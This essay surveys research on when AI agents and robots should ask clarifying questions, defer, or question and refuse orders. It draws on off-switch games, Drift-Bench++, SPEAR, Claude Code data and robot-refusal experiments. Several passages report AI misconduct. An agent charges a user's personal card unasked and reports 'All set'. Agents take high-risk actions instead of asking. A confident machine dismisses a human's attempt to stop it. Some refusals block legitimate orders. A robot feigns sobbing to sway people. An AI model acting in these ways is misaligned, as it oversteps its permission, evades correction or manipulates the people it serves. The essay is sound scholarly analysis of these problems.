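The proof assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the human, that her choices follow from preferences that are at least roughly consistent, and that she is good at acting on them. The 2016 definition of the game also keeps θ fixed, so her preferences never change.

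Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax the assumption that she chooses well, and give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. How much human error the robot should tolerate depends on how sure it is. In the truck's case, suppose the coordinator makes the wrong call at some fixed rate. (Their own model is kinder to people, and makes errors rarer when more is at stake.)

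| Truck's confidence in its plan | Waiting beats acting if she errs less often than |
|---|---|
| 70% | 46% |
| 95% | 10% |
| 99% | 2% |

The main objection is that a machine 99% sure of a wrong reading has the same reasons to ignore the coordinator as one 99% sure of the right reading. When she tries to stop it, it concludes that she has probably made a mistake. The proof doesn't prevent this, because it concerns what a machine should do given its beliefs, and here the beliefs are wrong.

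Designers can keep a machine uncertain, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too much uncertainty defers so often that it is of little use. The machine's confidence needs to match how often it is right, and assistance games assume this match without showing how to achieve it. The objection seems correct to me as a limit on the theory, but it does not undermine the more modest conclusion that a machine with well-founded doubts should defer.

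A machine's incentive to defer to a human also depends on what each of them knows. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a machine always has an incentive to defer to a human who knows everything it knows, and none if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, a better-informed human in some cases gives the machine a reason to defer less. Keeping the coordinator up to date is still sensible, but it does not guarantee that the truck will leave more decisions to her.

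Assistance games were long too hard to solve outside small examples. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits the AssistanceZero system with the first scalable method, which worked in Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. But most agents that people use at work are language models, and experiments are needed to test whether they ask what was meant at the right time.

### Tests with users who leave things out

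In *Drift-Bench*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took tasks that at least two of three moderately capable models could complete when the request was full and accurate, then introduced faults into the requests. Performance fell by about 40%, and in 70% of cases the agents took high-risk actions instead of asking. Letting agents ask questions helped when they worked on operating systems and databases, which they could inspect themselves. It made performance worse when they worked through outside services whose inner workings were hidden, which Bao and colleagues attribute to context overload.

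In September 2026, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, extended the benchmark as Drift-Bench++. It keeps the four classes of fault from the original:

- **Intention:** the wording hides the goal. A shopper describes her situation and never asks for anything.
- **Premise:** the request rests on a false assumption. A shopper supposes that the shop has no wide-leg jeans in her size, and settles for straight-leg ones.
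- **Parameter:** a necessary detail is missing. A shopper with a $20 limit asks for "options that fit my budget".
- **Expression:** the words are vague or ambiguous. A traveller wants to cancel "my reservations for that trip", which could mean one booking or two.

The researchers checked by computer that each fault had its intended effect. When the $20 limit was left out, for example, 25 purchases matched the request instead of 14.

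A typical simulated user starts with 10 units of patience and loses 2 for each question and 4 for each proposal she rejects. The agent can look things up without using any. When her patience runs out, the agent has to submit its best guess. Users may also change their goals without saying so, either as their patience runs down or because a question has made them think again. In one episode, an agent asked a shopper what she meant by "natural hair", and the question led her to add a requirement for quality materials, which she did not tell the agent about. The benchmark scores each submission against the goal the user has at that moment.

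The table gives average scores out of 100 for agents built on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with one fault in each request. The shop task allows partial credit, and the other two tasks are pass or fail. The "learning" agent keeps a list of what the user wants, checks its proposals against the list, and uses lessons about asking from earlier episodes in later ones.

| Agent | Online shop | Retail service | Airline service |
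|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks, goal may change | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Asks freely, goal may change | 54.8 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| Learning agent, goal may change | 58.0 | 71.4 | 59.5 |
| Never asks, goal fixed | 61.6 | 73.4 | 56.9 |
| Asks freely, goal fixed | 62.5 | 86.9 | 62.5 |
| Learning agent, goal fixed | 62.7 | 86.4 | 63.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents remain far from what they could achieve with full information, but they publish no score for that condition. The results with a fixed goal can't stand in for that score, because those requests still contain faults. They do show how much unannounced changes matter. In the shop and the retail service, an agent that never asked questions did better with a fixed goal than the learning agent did with a changing one.

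Asking freely added 2 points in the shop and 18 in the retail service. Zhang and colleagues think questions help more where mistakes have larger consequences, since the service agents change orders and bookings in the simulation. This fits the calculation for the truck. But the questions were also better in the retail service, where 59% were about something the user wanted that the agent had not yet found out, compared with 36% in the shop.

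The agent that "never asks" can still learn what people want by proposing something, having it rejected and using the complaint. This amounts to asking a question with twice the effort. Asking would probably have a larger benefit over a true one-way command than over this agent.

Asking questions helped more when requests contained more faults. With four faults in each airline request, the score fell to 6.8 when the agent asked no questions and to 46.5 when it did. The user's behavior affected the score about as much as the agent's. In the retail service, an agent that asked freely scored 77.3 with users who relied on its guidance and volunteered details, and 41.3 with users who avoided committing themselves and refused to answer half its questions.

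Changing goals produced a distinctive failure, in which the agent identified the user's original goal correctly but missed the change. In retail tasks where the change altered the right answer, 72% of the wrong final submissions from the agent that asked questions freely would have been right for the old goal.

Of the published methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, Calibrate-Then-Act comes closest to calculating expected values, since it compares the expected loss from acting in doubt with the loss from asking. In the shop, it found out everything the user had left unsaid in 48% of cases, compared with 34% for free asking. Yet it scored slightly lower than free asking, at 53.2, and left users with less patience. Another method, which tracked uncertain parts of the request in a graph, scored 45.6, worse than never asking. Evidently, an agent can learn what the user wants and still fail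 to find it in the shop.

All these results rely on simulated users, which is a weakness. Zhang and colleagues chose how patient the users were and how often they changed their minds, so the scores don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. To check whether such faults occur in practice, they examined 16,596 sessions recorded over ten weeks on an unnamed deployed agent platform. Two language models judged whether users later had to repair or revise their requests. Among the sessions on which the models strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted. All four classes of fault appeared, as did every kind of goal change in the benchmark.

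Sessions with a mismatch took more tool calls and received lower quality scores than comparable sessions without one. This supports the choice of which faults to count, but it does not show that asking a question would have prevented those faults. The 23.7% figure also excludes every session in which the user wrote only once.

### Permission to book and permission to pay

Some questions are worth asking even when the machine can guess the answer. *SPEAR*, a position paper from October (Long and Chilton, 2026), gives the example of a user who tells an agent, "Book my flight for the HCOMP conference." The agent finds a suitable flight and tries to pay from the company account, which has expired. It then charges the user's personal card, which is saved on the booking page, and reports, "Your flight is booked. All set."

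The agent understood and completed the order, but it mistakenly treated permission to book the flight as permission to choose how to pay. It should have asked whether it could use the card, or at least reported afterward which card it had charged. Asking which flight the user meant would not have helped.

SPEAR stands for five parts of keeping an agent aligned with its user, and Long and Chilton use the same trip to illustrate each one.

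*Specification* means agreeing on what the user wants. For example, a user asks an agent for an "affordable and convenient" flight from New York to Washington. The agent proposes LaGuardia to Reagan National for under $400, between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the user replies that JFK would be fine if it saved at least $100. Correcting a concrete proposal is easier than answering an open question such as "What do you mean by convenient?"

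*Process* is deciding when to act, ask, defer or pause. The payment card belongs here.

*Evaluation* means giving the user enough evidence to judge the result. "Your flight is confirmed" is not enough if the flight lands half an hour after the deadline she gave.

*Adaptation* is deciding what to carry forward. The $100 rule may suit this trip and not the next.

*Recalibration* concerns the user's expectations, which change as she works with the agent. After several good bookings, she may check only the summary, or assume that the agent has stored a preference when it has not.

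The payment case is hard to settle by calculating expected values. Suppose the agent is 97% sure that the user would rather pay with her own card than miss the flight. With the numbers from the truck example, it should pay without asking. A designer could raise the penalty for an unauthorised payment until the agent asked, but that would only encode a judgment someone had already made about whose decision it was. Predicting that a person would agree is different from having her agreement, and people usually insist on the difference when their money is involved.

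But an agent can't ask permission for every choice its instructions leave open. Users wouldn't want to approve which airline it checks first, for example. A reasonable rule might be to ask before using anything of the user's that the instructions didn't mention, such as her money, personal data or name. Long and Chilton don't propose a rule this specific, and they report no experiment, so the case shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

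### How often deployed agents ask

The best public data on how often a deployed agent asks questions come from Anthropic's study of Claude Code, which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the study, puts the rate of clarification requests on the most complex tasks at 16.4% of turns and the rate of human interruptions at 7.1%.

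Not every stop reflects doubt about what the person meant. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the third is strictly a clarification request, although choosing between approaches often also settles what the person wants. The last would have caught the payment card.

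Asking more often on harder tasks is a good sign, but the rate of questions doesn't show whether they came at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some may have been unnecessary, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may explain part of the pattern. Coding agents also sometimes fail to ask when they should, as when they misread underspecified instructions in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied.

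Most actions have low stakes. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, Anthropic's own model judged only 0.8% to be irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). If mistakes are usually easy to undo, agents can reasonably act without asking most of the time and save their questions for the few actions that are hard to undo.

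Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and urges other developers to do the same, but the study does not compare models with and without this training. Zhang and colleagues describe two other projects that train models to converse better. CollabLLM rewards a model for how a whole conversation turns out instead of for its next reply, and UserRL trains agents by trial and error with simulated users. The Drift-Bench++ experiments included neither, so it is unclear how much such training would raise scores. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an agent trained on simulated users might learn the simulator's quirks.

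Their learning agent offers a modest preview, because it improves its questions without retraining. After each batch of episodes, it reviews which questions produced useful answers and which wasted patience, and keeps up to eight general lessons. It beat free asking by about 3 to 4 points in each domain, but much of that gain came from its list and its checks. A version with the list and checks but no lessons scored 56.9 in the shop, 71.6 in the retail service and 57.5 for the airline, so the lessons added a point or two in two domains and nothing in the third.

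The same experiments show that asking well involves more than choosing a relevant topic. When the agent ran on GPT-5.5 in the shop, 76% of the learning version's questions were about something still unknown, compared with 69% for free asking. But the learning version less often discovered everything the user wanted, and its score fell from 50.8 to 48.0.

### Too many questions and approval by habit

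The simplest way to make a machine ask more often is to lower the level of doubt at which it stops. In *A Context Alignment Pre-processor for Enhancing the Coherence of Human-LLM Dialog*, Wei (2026) proposes a program that compares each new instruction with the recent conversation. If they differ too much, the program pauses and asks whether the user has changed the subject. Wei has not yet tested the design, and warns that setting the similarity threshold too high would produce too many questions.

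Similarity to the conversation also seems the wrong thing to measure. "Take the spare pump to the next bridge" fits a conversation about pumps and bridges, so the machine would not ask about it, even if it were unclear which bridge was meant. It might question a clear request to check tomorrow's weather, because the topic is new.

Needless questions have a cost that the calculation for a single question leaves out, because they can change how people answer later ones. Suppose the coordinator has become so used to the truck's requests that she approves every plan without reading it. Her approval now tells the truck nothing. Proposing the plan is worth exactly what acting on it is worth, less the cost of interrupting her:

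1 − 2 = −1

In the off-switch game, likewise, a robot gains nothing by waiting for a human whose response doesn't depend on whether the action is good. Habitual approval may be worse than no approval at all, since the record will show that a person agreed. (A question about an immoral order carries a different risk, because it can suggest that the machine is willing to comply.)

It is hard to tell from usage data how much approval is habit. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions less often but interrupt more, so many of them are evidently still watching. Anthropic takes this as a reason not to require human approval of every action, which it expects would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The evidence comes almost entirely from programming, where people can test the result. A traveller cannot test a flight booking, and may find out about the card only when the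 bill arrives.

Long and Chilton describe how habit can also change what an agent treats as normal. In one example, a user's company account is unavailable, so she writes, "Use my personal card this time; I will request reimbursement." On the next trip the agent suggests the same card, and she accepts because it is convenient. After a few more trips she is regularly lending her employer money, although she never decided to. Long and Chilton suggest the agent should raise the question again when circumstances change, for example by telling her the company account is working again and asking whether to switch back.

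A standing permission can replace many small questions with one that the user thinks about carefully. She might tell the agent to book any flight under $400 without asking. But the permission has to cover the choices that matter to her. If it sets a price limit without naming a card, the agent could charge her own card again.

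## How a machine should question or refuse an order

A machine can understand an order and still have good reason not to carry it out, just as a person who is asked "Could you deliver the package?" may know what the speaker wants and still say no. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, treat understanding a directive and accepting it as separate steps, and list five conditions a robot should check before accepting.

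Briggs and Scheutz begin with whether the machine knows how to do the task. If the flood coordinator tells her truck to start the pump and nobody has programmed it to do so, it should reply that it doesn't know how. Briggs and Scheutz would also like a robot to work out whether it could learn the task, who could teach it, and how long that would take compared with how long the person expects the job to last. The truck could then say, "I don't know how, but the depot crew could show me in ten minutes," and the coordinator could decide whether to have it taught.

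The robot should next consider its capacity, both whether it can do the task now and whether it normally can. The truck should tell the coordinator whether the problem is temporary, because she may decide to wait for a mechanic if its lift has jammed, but she needs another vehicle if the lift was never strong enough for this pump.

The third condition is priority and timing. If the truck is carrying oxygen to the hospital when she orders it to move the pump, it should tell her that the two jobs conflict and when it will be free. She can then put the pump first if it matters more.

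Under role and obligation, the robot checks whether the person is entitled to give it the order. Briggs and colleagues imagine a robot that follows a stranger down the street because the stranger told it to, when it should have answered that it takes instructions only from its own team. They also imagine a care-home robot that leaves the common area, where it is supposed to stay, because a resident wants help in their room. A flat refusal would be unkind, so the robot might explain that it has to stay and offer to call a nurse.

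The last condition is permissibility, meaning whether the action would break a norm. If the coordinator tells the truck to park in the ambulance bay, the truck should say that it would block ambulances, and preferably suggest another place to park.

Briggs and Scheutz turned the last two conditions into rules that a robot can apply:

obliged to do X, and not permitted to leave X undone → adopt X as a goal

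An order from a supervisor creates an obligation, except for some goals that only administrators may order. In the example, the robot may leave an action undone if it might harm anyone, including the robot. Under these rules, the robot refuses whenever it is allowed to, without weighing the harm against what the order would achieve. Speedy would therefore have refused the trip for selenium however many lives depended on it, unless somebody had written an exception.

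The researchers demonstrated the system with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing on a desk. A person with the right authority ordered it to walk forward. It had no record of any danger, so it accepted the goal, but its sonar then found nothing ahead to stand on. It replied that it could not go on "as there is no support ahead". The person repeated the order. The robot had now recorded the missing support, so the order failed the permissibility check, and it answered, "But, it is unsafe." The person promised to catch it. The robot said okay and, when ordered again, walked forward.

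The objection served its purpose, because the robot said what was wrong and the person supplied the fact that resolved the problem. But the robot accepted the promise without checking it, and someone who wanted the robot broken could have made the same promise. The researchers had also staged the demonstration and written the explanations for each kind of failure by hand.

### What people do when a robot protests

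An objection achieves little if the person repeats the order. Briggs and Scheutz had earlier designed an experiment to see whether people would. Participants believed they were testing how well a robot, a Nao, followed spoken instructions. The room held three towers of drinks cans, and as each participant came in, the robot placed the last can on the red tower and expressed pride in the tower. The participant then had to order the robot to knock down at least one tower. The experimenters added that knocking down more would test the system better.

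The robot knocked down the yellow and blue towers without complaint. When someone told it to knock down the red one, it answered, "But I just built the red tower." It replied, "Please, I worked really hard on it" to a second order. After the third, it said "Please, no", knelt with its head in its hands and made sobbing noises. It obeyed the fourth. An experimenter outside the room listened in and controlled the robot throughout, so the experiment tests how people react to a protest, not whether a machine can determine when to make one.

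In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz report that about half of the participants left the red tower standing when the robot protested. In a comparison group, where the robot did not protest, every participant had the robot knock it down. Later versions gave similar results, and Briggs and colleagues report that between a third and a half of participants stopped before the robot ran out of protests. Nearly everyone who had not been saving the red tower for last responded to the protest by sending the robot to a different tower.

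The effect did not depend on whether the protesting robot had built the tower itself or was speaking up for another robot's work. It also appeared with a robot that did not look human. *When Robots Object* tested whether the voice was responsible. Of 42 students, half heard the protests and half read them on a laptop, with a typed crying face in place of the sobs. Eight of 21 spared the tower after the spoken protest and 11 of 21 after the written one, a difference well within chance. (Oddly, the researchers conclude from a further analysis that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, although their own counts lean the other way.)

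It is less clear what persuaded people. Among those who gave a reason for sparing the tower, four of the six who heard the robot mentioned its emotional display, and ten of the eleven who read its words mentioned its reluctance. In both versions the robot gave a reason and showed distress, so the results don't show how much the reason alone would have persuaded people. Giving way was also easy because knocking down one tower was enough to complete the task. People working to a deadline might be less willing to give way.

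### When a question sounds like consent

If an order is wrong on every reading, asking which reading the person meant can mislead them. Suppose someone tells a robot to punch "the student" when two students are in the room. The robot asks whether he means Alice or Bob. He says Alice, and the robot refuses because punching is forbidden. It was never going to hit anyone, but its question suggested that it might, and its refusal to punch Alice left open whether it would punch Bob.

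The example comes from Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*. They explain the effect with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which people expect each other to ask only for relevant information that they need. Knowing which student he means is relevant only to someone prepared to punch one of them. The calculation for the truck's questions supports the same conclusion, because a question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the machine does. It is therefore reasonable for people to take the robot's question as a sign of willingness, even though the question is misleading evidence.

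The software produced this evidence because it asked its question as soon as it found two possible meanings for a phrase, and checked whether the action was permissible only after the person had answered. Jackson and Williams knew of only one robot architecture, DIARC, that could both ask such questions and reason about morality. DIARC, which Briggs and Scheutz had used, had this flaw.

Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, tested what people infer when a robot asks a clarifying question. They asked 47 people online to imagine a robot with some basic ethical training, standing in front of two computers that were important laboratory equipment. Participants answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 7. They then imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and hearing it ask whether they meant the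 one on the left or the one on the right, and answered the same questions again.

| Question | Average before | Average after | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the robot think it permissible to destroy a computer? | 3.13 | 4.62 | 1319 |
| Would the robot comply with an order to do so? | 4.15 | 5.17 | 1099 |
| Do you think it permissible? | 2.38 | 3.83 | 1069 |

A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Here the hypotheses are that ratings rose and that they did not. Researchers conventionally call a factor above 100 extreme evidence. The factor measures how sure one can be that ratings rose. The size of the rise is a separate measure, and average ratings rose by between 1 and 1.5 points.

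The last row is the most worrying, because it suggests that the robot's question changed what people themselves thought acceptable. But this experiment had no control group, and people may have changed their answers just because the researchers asked them twice. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, repeated it with 60 people. About half of them read a version in which the order was to inspect the computer, not destroy it, and the robot asked which one to inspect. Ratings rose more among those who read about destruction. The Bayes factor for this difference was 9,398 for what people thought the robot found acceptable and 107 for what they found acceptable themselves.

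The third experiment in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* used videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, and an order to knock over a computer. Jackson and Williams showed the videos to 58 people, with the control group again seeing an inspection video. On both questions, ratings rose by about one standard deviation more than in the control group (Bayes factors of 331 and 310), which psychologists usually consider a large effect.

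These control groups differed from the others in the human's request as well as the robot's reply. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the request itself could have caused the shift, and that they do not know what people inferred from it. Viewers who see someone in a laboratory calmly ask a robot to knock over a computer may suppose that the computer is junk, and may think no better of vandalism than before. "Weakening moral norms" is therefore a strong description of the result, especially as participants gave their second ratings within minutes and nobody checked whether the change lasted or affected their behavior.

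### Judging every reading before asking

The remedy is to do the moral reasoning first. When an order is ambiguous, Jackson and Williams's program works as follows:

1. It lists the possible readings of the order.
2. For each reading, it makes a temporary copy of its model of the world and looks there for a series of actions that would carry out the order. It checks that none of these actions, and none of the states they lead to, is forbidden, and that the robot has what it needs to perform them.
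3. It sorts the readings into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and records why each unacceptable one failed.
4. If no reading is acceptable, it explains what is wrong with each and waits. If exactly one is acceptable, it announces that it assumes the person meant that one, and starts. If several are acceptable, it asks which of those the person meant and leaves out the rest.

They tried this on a simulated robot with a red notebook, a green notebook, a plastic vase and a fragile vase. The robot was forbidden to destroy anything or to pick up the fragile vase. When told to get the notebook, it asked whether the person meant the red one or the green one. When told to destroy the notebook, it said that it could not destroy either one because destroying was forbidden. When told to get the vase, it said that it was assuming the person meant the plastic one, explained that it could not get the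 fragile one, and went to fetch the plastic one.

In a test of people's reactions, 80 participants each watched one of two videos. In both, an office worker arrives first in the morning, decides that this deserves a bonus and asks a Pepper robot to steal the cash box. In one video, the robot asks whether to steal the green box or the red one. In the other, it gives the new program's reply that it can steal neither because stealing is forbidden. Viewers of the second video judged the reply more appropriate and the robot more intelligent, even though the program's English was rather stilted.

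Because both groups heard the same request, this experiment avoids the weakness of the earlier ones. Those who saw the refusal were much less likely to think that the robot considered the theft permissible, with a Bayes factor of 12,924. They also considered it less permissible themselves, with a Bayes factor of 18.7. The robot's reply therefore seems to affect people's own judgment, though the evidence, while good, is far weaker than the four-figure Bayes factors of 2018. Since nobody rated the theft beforehand, the results don't show whether the question made it seem more acceptable or the refusal made it seem less so. The comparison also slightly favors the new program, because the first video ended with the question, while the old software would have gone on to refuse once the worker had chosen a box. Jackson and Williams expect that showing this refusal would have narrowed the gap but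 not closed it.

The program has trouble with very vague orders. "Take the thing to the place" could have thousands of readings, too many to simulate or mention. Jackson and Williams (2020), in an earlier version of *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, also point out that if an order has dozens of forbidden readings and one innocent one, acting on the innocent one would be harmless but may not be what the person meant. They let the robot go ahead because stopping to confirm would slow down people acting in good faith, but they suggest asking first where a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

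A larger limitation is that the robot has to recognise the forbidden act. The office worker used the word "steal". If he had said "bring me the cash box", the same rule would have helped only if the robot could work out that the money was not his to take. The plank robot lacked this kind of knowledge when it went to the neighbour's fence.

### How harsh a refusal should be

Refusing someone on moral grounds implies that they should not have asked. Linguists call this a threat to "face", the public image that people want others to respect. Briggs and colleagues expected that a robot's refusal should threaten face in proportion to how bad the request was, and reported an experiment with 58 people recruited online.

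The participants watched videos in which a Pepper robot teaches two people to play Battleship. One player leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to look in the absent player's wallet for money. The robot's mild reply is a question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?" Its harsh reply is a rebuke: "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply and rated the robot after each.

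People thought the rebuke was much too harsh for the hint, and liked the robot less after it. They thought the mild question was not harsh enough for the wallet, but the evidence for this was weaker, and they did not clearly like the robot less. Briggs and colleagues conclude that a robot in doubt should choose the milder response. The robot may also have misunderstood, and a mild question does no damage if the wallet turns out to belong to the person asking.

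The question about which computer to destroy made the request seem more acceptable, but the mild question and the rebuke did not. The researchers suspect this is because neither of them suggested that the robot might eventually comply. A robot can evidently respond with a question without making the request seem more acceptable, as long as it asks whether to carry out the request at all.

A follow-up study with 118 people varied the gender of the person asking and the robot's apparent gender. Men liked a male-presenting robot more after it refused harshly, but liked a female-presenting one less. Participants also judged the robot less harsh when its apparent gender matched their own. Designers could use such findings to make refusals easier to accept, but that would build people's prejudices into the machine.

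Because wording matters, Briggs and colleagues argued against letting a neural language model write a robot's refusals. They objected that models such as GPT-3 produce fluent text without regard for whether it is accurate or moral. This warning is less applicable now that developers train language models to decline harmful requests. A language model also receives the whole order before it replies, so it need not ask "left or right?" before considering whether to destroy a computer. It might still ask, and people would presumably draw the same conclusion from the same words. A simple test for any such model would be to give it an order that is both ambiguous and wrong.

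### The case against machines that refuse

A machine that can refuse orders will sometimes refuse legitimate ones, and if bad orders are rare, most of its refusals may be mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 out of 100,000 orders are wrong. The machine refuses 95 of them, but also refuses 1% of the 99,900 legitimate orders, which is 999. Only 95 of its 1,094 refusals, or about 9%, are then justified. The same problem arises whenever bad orders are much rarer than mistaken refusals.

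The harm done by mistaken objections depends on whether the person can answer them. If the machine gives its reason and the person can reply, as in the demonstration on the desk, each mistake might take half a minute to resolve, or about eight hours in total over 100,000 orders. If the refusal is final, 999 legitimate jobs don't get done. The low share of justified objections is also a reason to use the mild wording, since most of the people the machine objected to would be innocent.

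But an objection that anyone can overrule will not stop somebody who means harm. A reasonable compromise is for the machine to drop most objections once it is given an explanation, but to maintain the few that concern serious and permanent damage unless someone with more authority overrules them. Briggs and Scheutz's distinction between supervisors and administrators could be extended to do this.

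Silently ignoring an order would be worse than openly questioning or refusing it. A machine could avoid an argument by appearing to accept an order and then not carrying it out, but the person would make plans that relied on the work being done. Briggs and colleagues reject this as a form of deception that could also make people lose trust in the robot once they found out.

Another objection is that refusal takes authority away from people. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* asked, not very seriously, whether the work set a precedent that could doom humanity. It answered that robots could never obey everyone they met, and that computers that did so would cause a destructive mess. This is true, and a robot has to ignore strangers' orders if its owner is to keep control of it. But this argument only defends refusals based on role, and doesn't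 justify a robot refusing its own supervisor on moral grounds.

People usually compare a robot that questions or refuses orders to a soldier. In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, the interviewer suggested to Briggs that soldiers learn to follow orders but must also use judgment when an order seems illegal, and he agreed. The comparison is limited because a soldier is held responsible for refusing wrongly, and a machine can't be. Whoever gave the machine its norms bears that responsibility and also holds much of the authority. Briggs and colleagues acknowledge that moral checks put the standards of an organisation or of society above the wishes of the individual giving the order. Whether this is acceptable depends on who sets those standards and whether anyone can challenge them.

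Orders to stop need separate treatment, because a machine that checked them against the five conditions might find grounds to refuse. A person can do a job that a machine refuses, or find someone else to do it, but they may have no way to prevent what the machine does next if it refuses to stop. The robot in the tower experiments always stopped when someone said "Stop", whatever it was doing.

The tower experiments also raise the possibility that robots could manipulate people. A robot got a third to a half of people to leave a tower standing by saying it had worked hard and pretending to cry. The robot had no feelings to hurt, and the towers were there to be knocked down. A company could use the same technique to stop customers from cancelling a subscription. In Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, a researcher named Wieringa says that people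 feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that can feign distress.

People do not defer to robots on every moral question, however. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) had participants read about a runaway train in a mine, where a repairman could save four miners by diverting it towards a fifth. Either a robot or a human assistant advised him what to do. Participants blamed the robot more than the human for its advice, and rated its moral trustworthiness at 3.7 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.5 for the human. These results exclude the many participants who thought it made no sense to blame a robot. The study was about advice in a written story, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals, but it suggests that people give a robot's moral opinion less weight than a person's.

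The obvious safeguard is for a machine to state its reason without sobbing. It might then persuade fewer people, but those it did persuade would be responding to something they could check. An honest protest should also work better when the reason is good. The tower experiments can't show whether it does, because the robot always gave the same weak reason. Researchers could repeat them with a robot that states its reason plainly, giving some participants a good reason and others a bad one. This would show whether people were weighing what the robot said or just felt sorry for it.

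## Talking with a machine about the rules it follows

If a machine refuses an order because of an outdated rule, settling the argument over that order leaves the rule in place, and the same argument will come back with the next order. Suppose the flood coordinator's truck has a rule against stopping in the ambulance bay. The hospital has moved its patients out, the bay is now the best place for the pump, and she wants the truck to suspend the rule until the patients return. Whether she can get it to do so depends on how the designers stored the rule and whom they allow to change it.

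### Rules fixed before the mission

The simplest policy is to write the rules in advance and not let anyone discuss them with the machine afterwards. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor does roughly this for armed robots. It sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapons, and it applies prohibitions, mainly from the laws of war, and obligations, from the mission's rules of engagement.

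1. Software turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. The governor checks the prohibitions, and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
3. It checks the obligations, and blocks the attack unless at least one requires it. The robot therefore never fires merely because it may.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the least harmful combination, and blocks the attack if even that would do too much damage for the importance of the target.

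In one simulation, an uncrewed aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a zone where it is allowed to attack. The control program proposes bombing them, but the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, the target is a convoy between a hospital and a block of flats. The governor finds a release point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in a nearby taxi. The demonstration uses invented weapon data and damage limits, and the design assumes that the sensors can distinguish soldiers from mourners.

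Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe the operator's role. Before a mission, the operator reads each obligation in plain language, along with related cases from the news, and accepts it. She also reads any prohibition that has changed since her training, then types her name to take responsibility. During the mission she can reverse the governor's decisions. One person can stop an attack without explanation, but allowing an attack that the governor has blocked requires coded approval from two people, who must first read why it was blocked. The system then reports that override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser not to let operators override a blocked attack at all.

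So communication again runs almost entirely one way, this time from the machine to the person. The governor explains a good deal to the operator, but if she knows that a building marked as a hospital closed last year, she can only override the constraint. She can't tell the governor that this building is an exception.

Arkin's team deliberately left out learning in the field. In an interview by Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin explained that they feared the robot would begin to generalise about what it could attack. One component does adjust itself. If an attack does more damage than predicted, the robot becomes less willing to use the weapon in similar circumstances, and may eventually stop attacking at all. This adjustment can only make the robot more restrained, and it responds to damage, not to anything the operator tells it. Arkin also thought it impossible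 to encode all the laws of war, and recommended such systems only for narrow situations like clearing a building. A fixed list of rules is easier to defend in those situations than in a flooded town.

The evidence is limited. An experimenter tested the operator's side by posing as a new user and confirmed that the screens showed the right obligations and prohibitions. Arkin and colleagues expected people who used the system to violate the laws of war less often, but they were still studying this and had not yet measured a reduction.

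### Asking a robot why it acted

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, built a system that lets people question a robot's rules and change them by talking. Their example is a robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch but has given it enough money for only one. It has two rules, written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

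⟨o⟩ G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

⟨o⟩ F (leave ∧ holding(o))

G means "always" and F means "eventually". The first rule forbids leaving the store with any object o that the robot has not bought. The second requires the robot to leave with every object. The ⟨o⟩ at the front makes the penalty for breaking a rule equal to the number of objects for which the rule fails.

| Plan | Objects stolen | Objects left behind |
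|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy one, steal the other | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both | 2 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The rule against stealing has the higher priority, so the planner first looks for the plans with the fewest thefts and uses the last column only to choose among those. Two plans tie, and the robot happens to buy the glasses. If the two rules had the same priority, the planner would multiply each rule's cost by a weight and add the results. With equal weights, buying one object and stealing the other would cost 1, the same as an honest purchase, so the rule alone would not be enough to rule out the theft.

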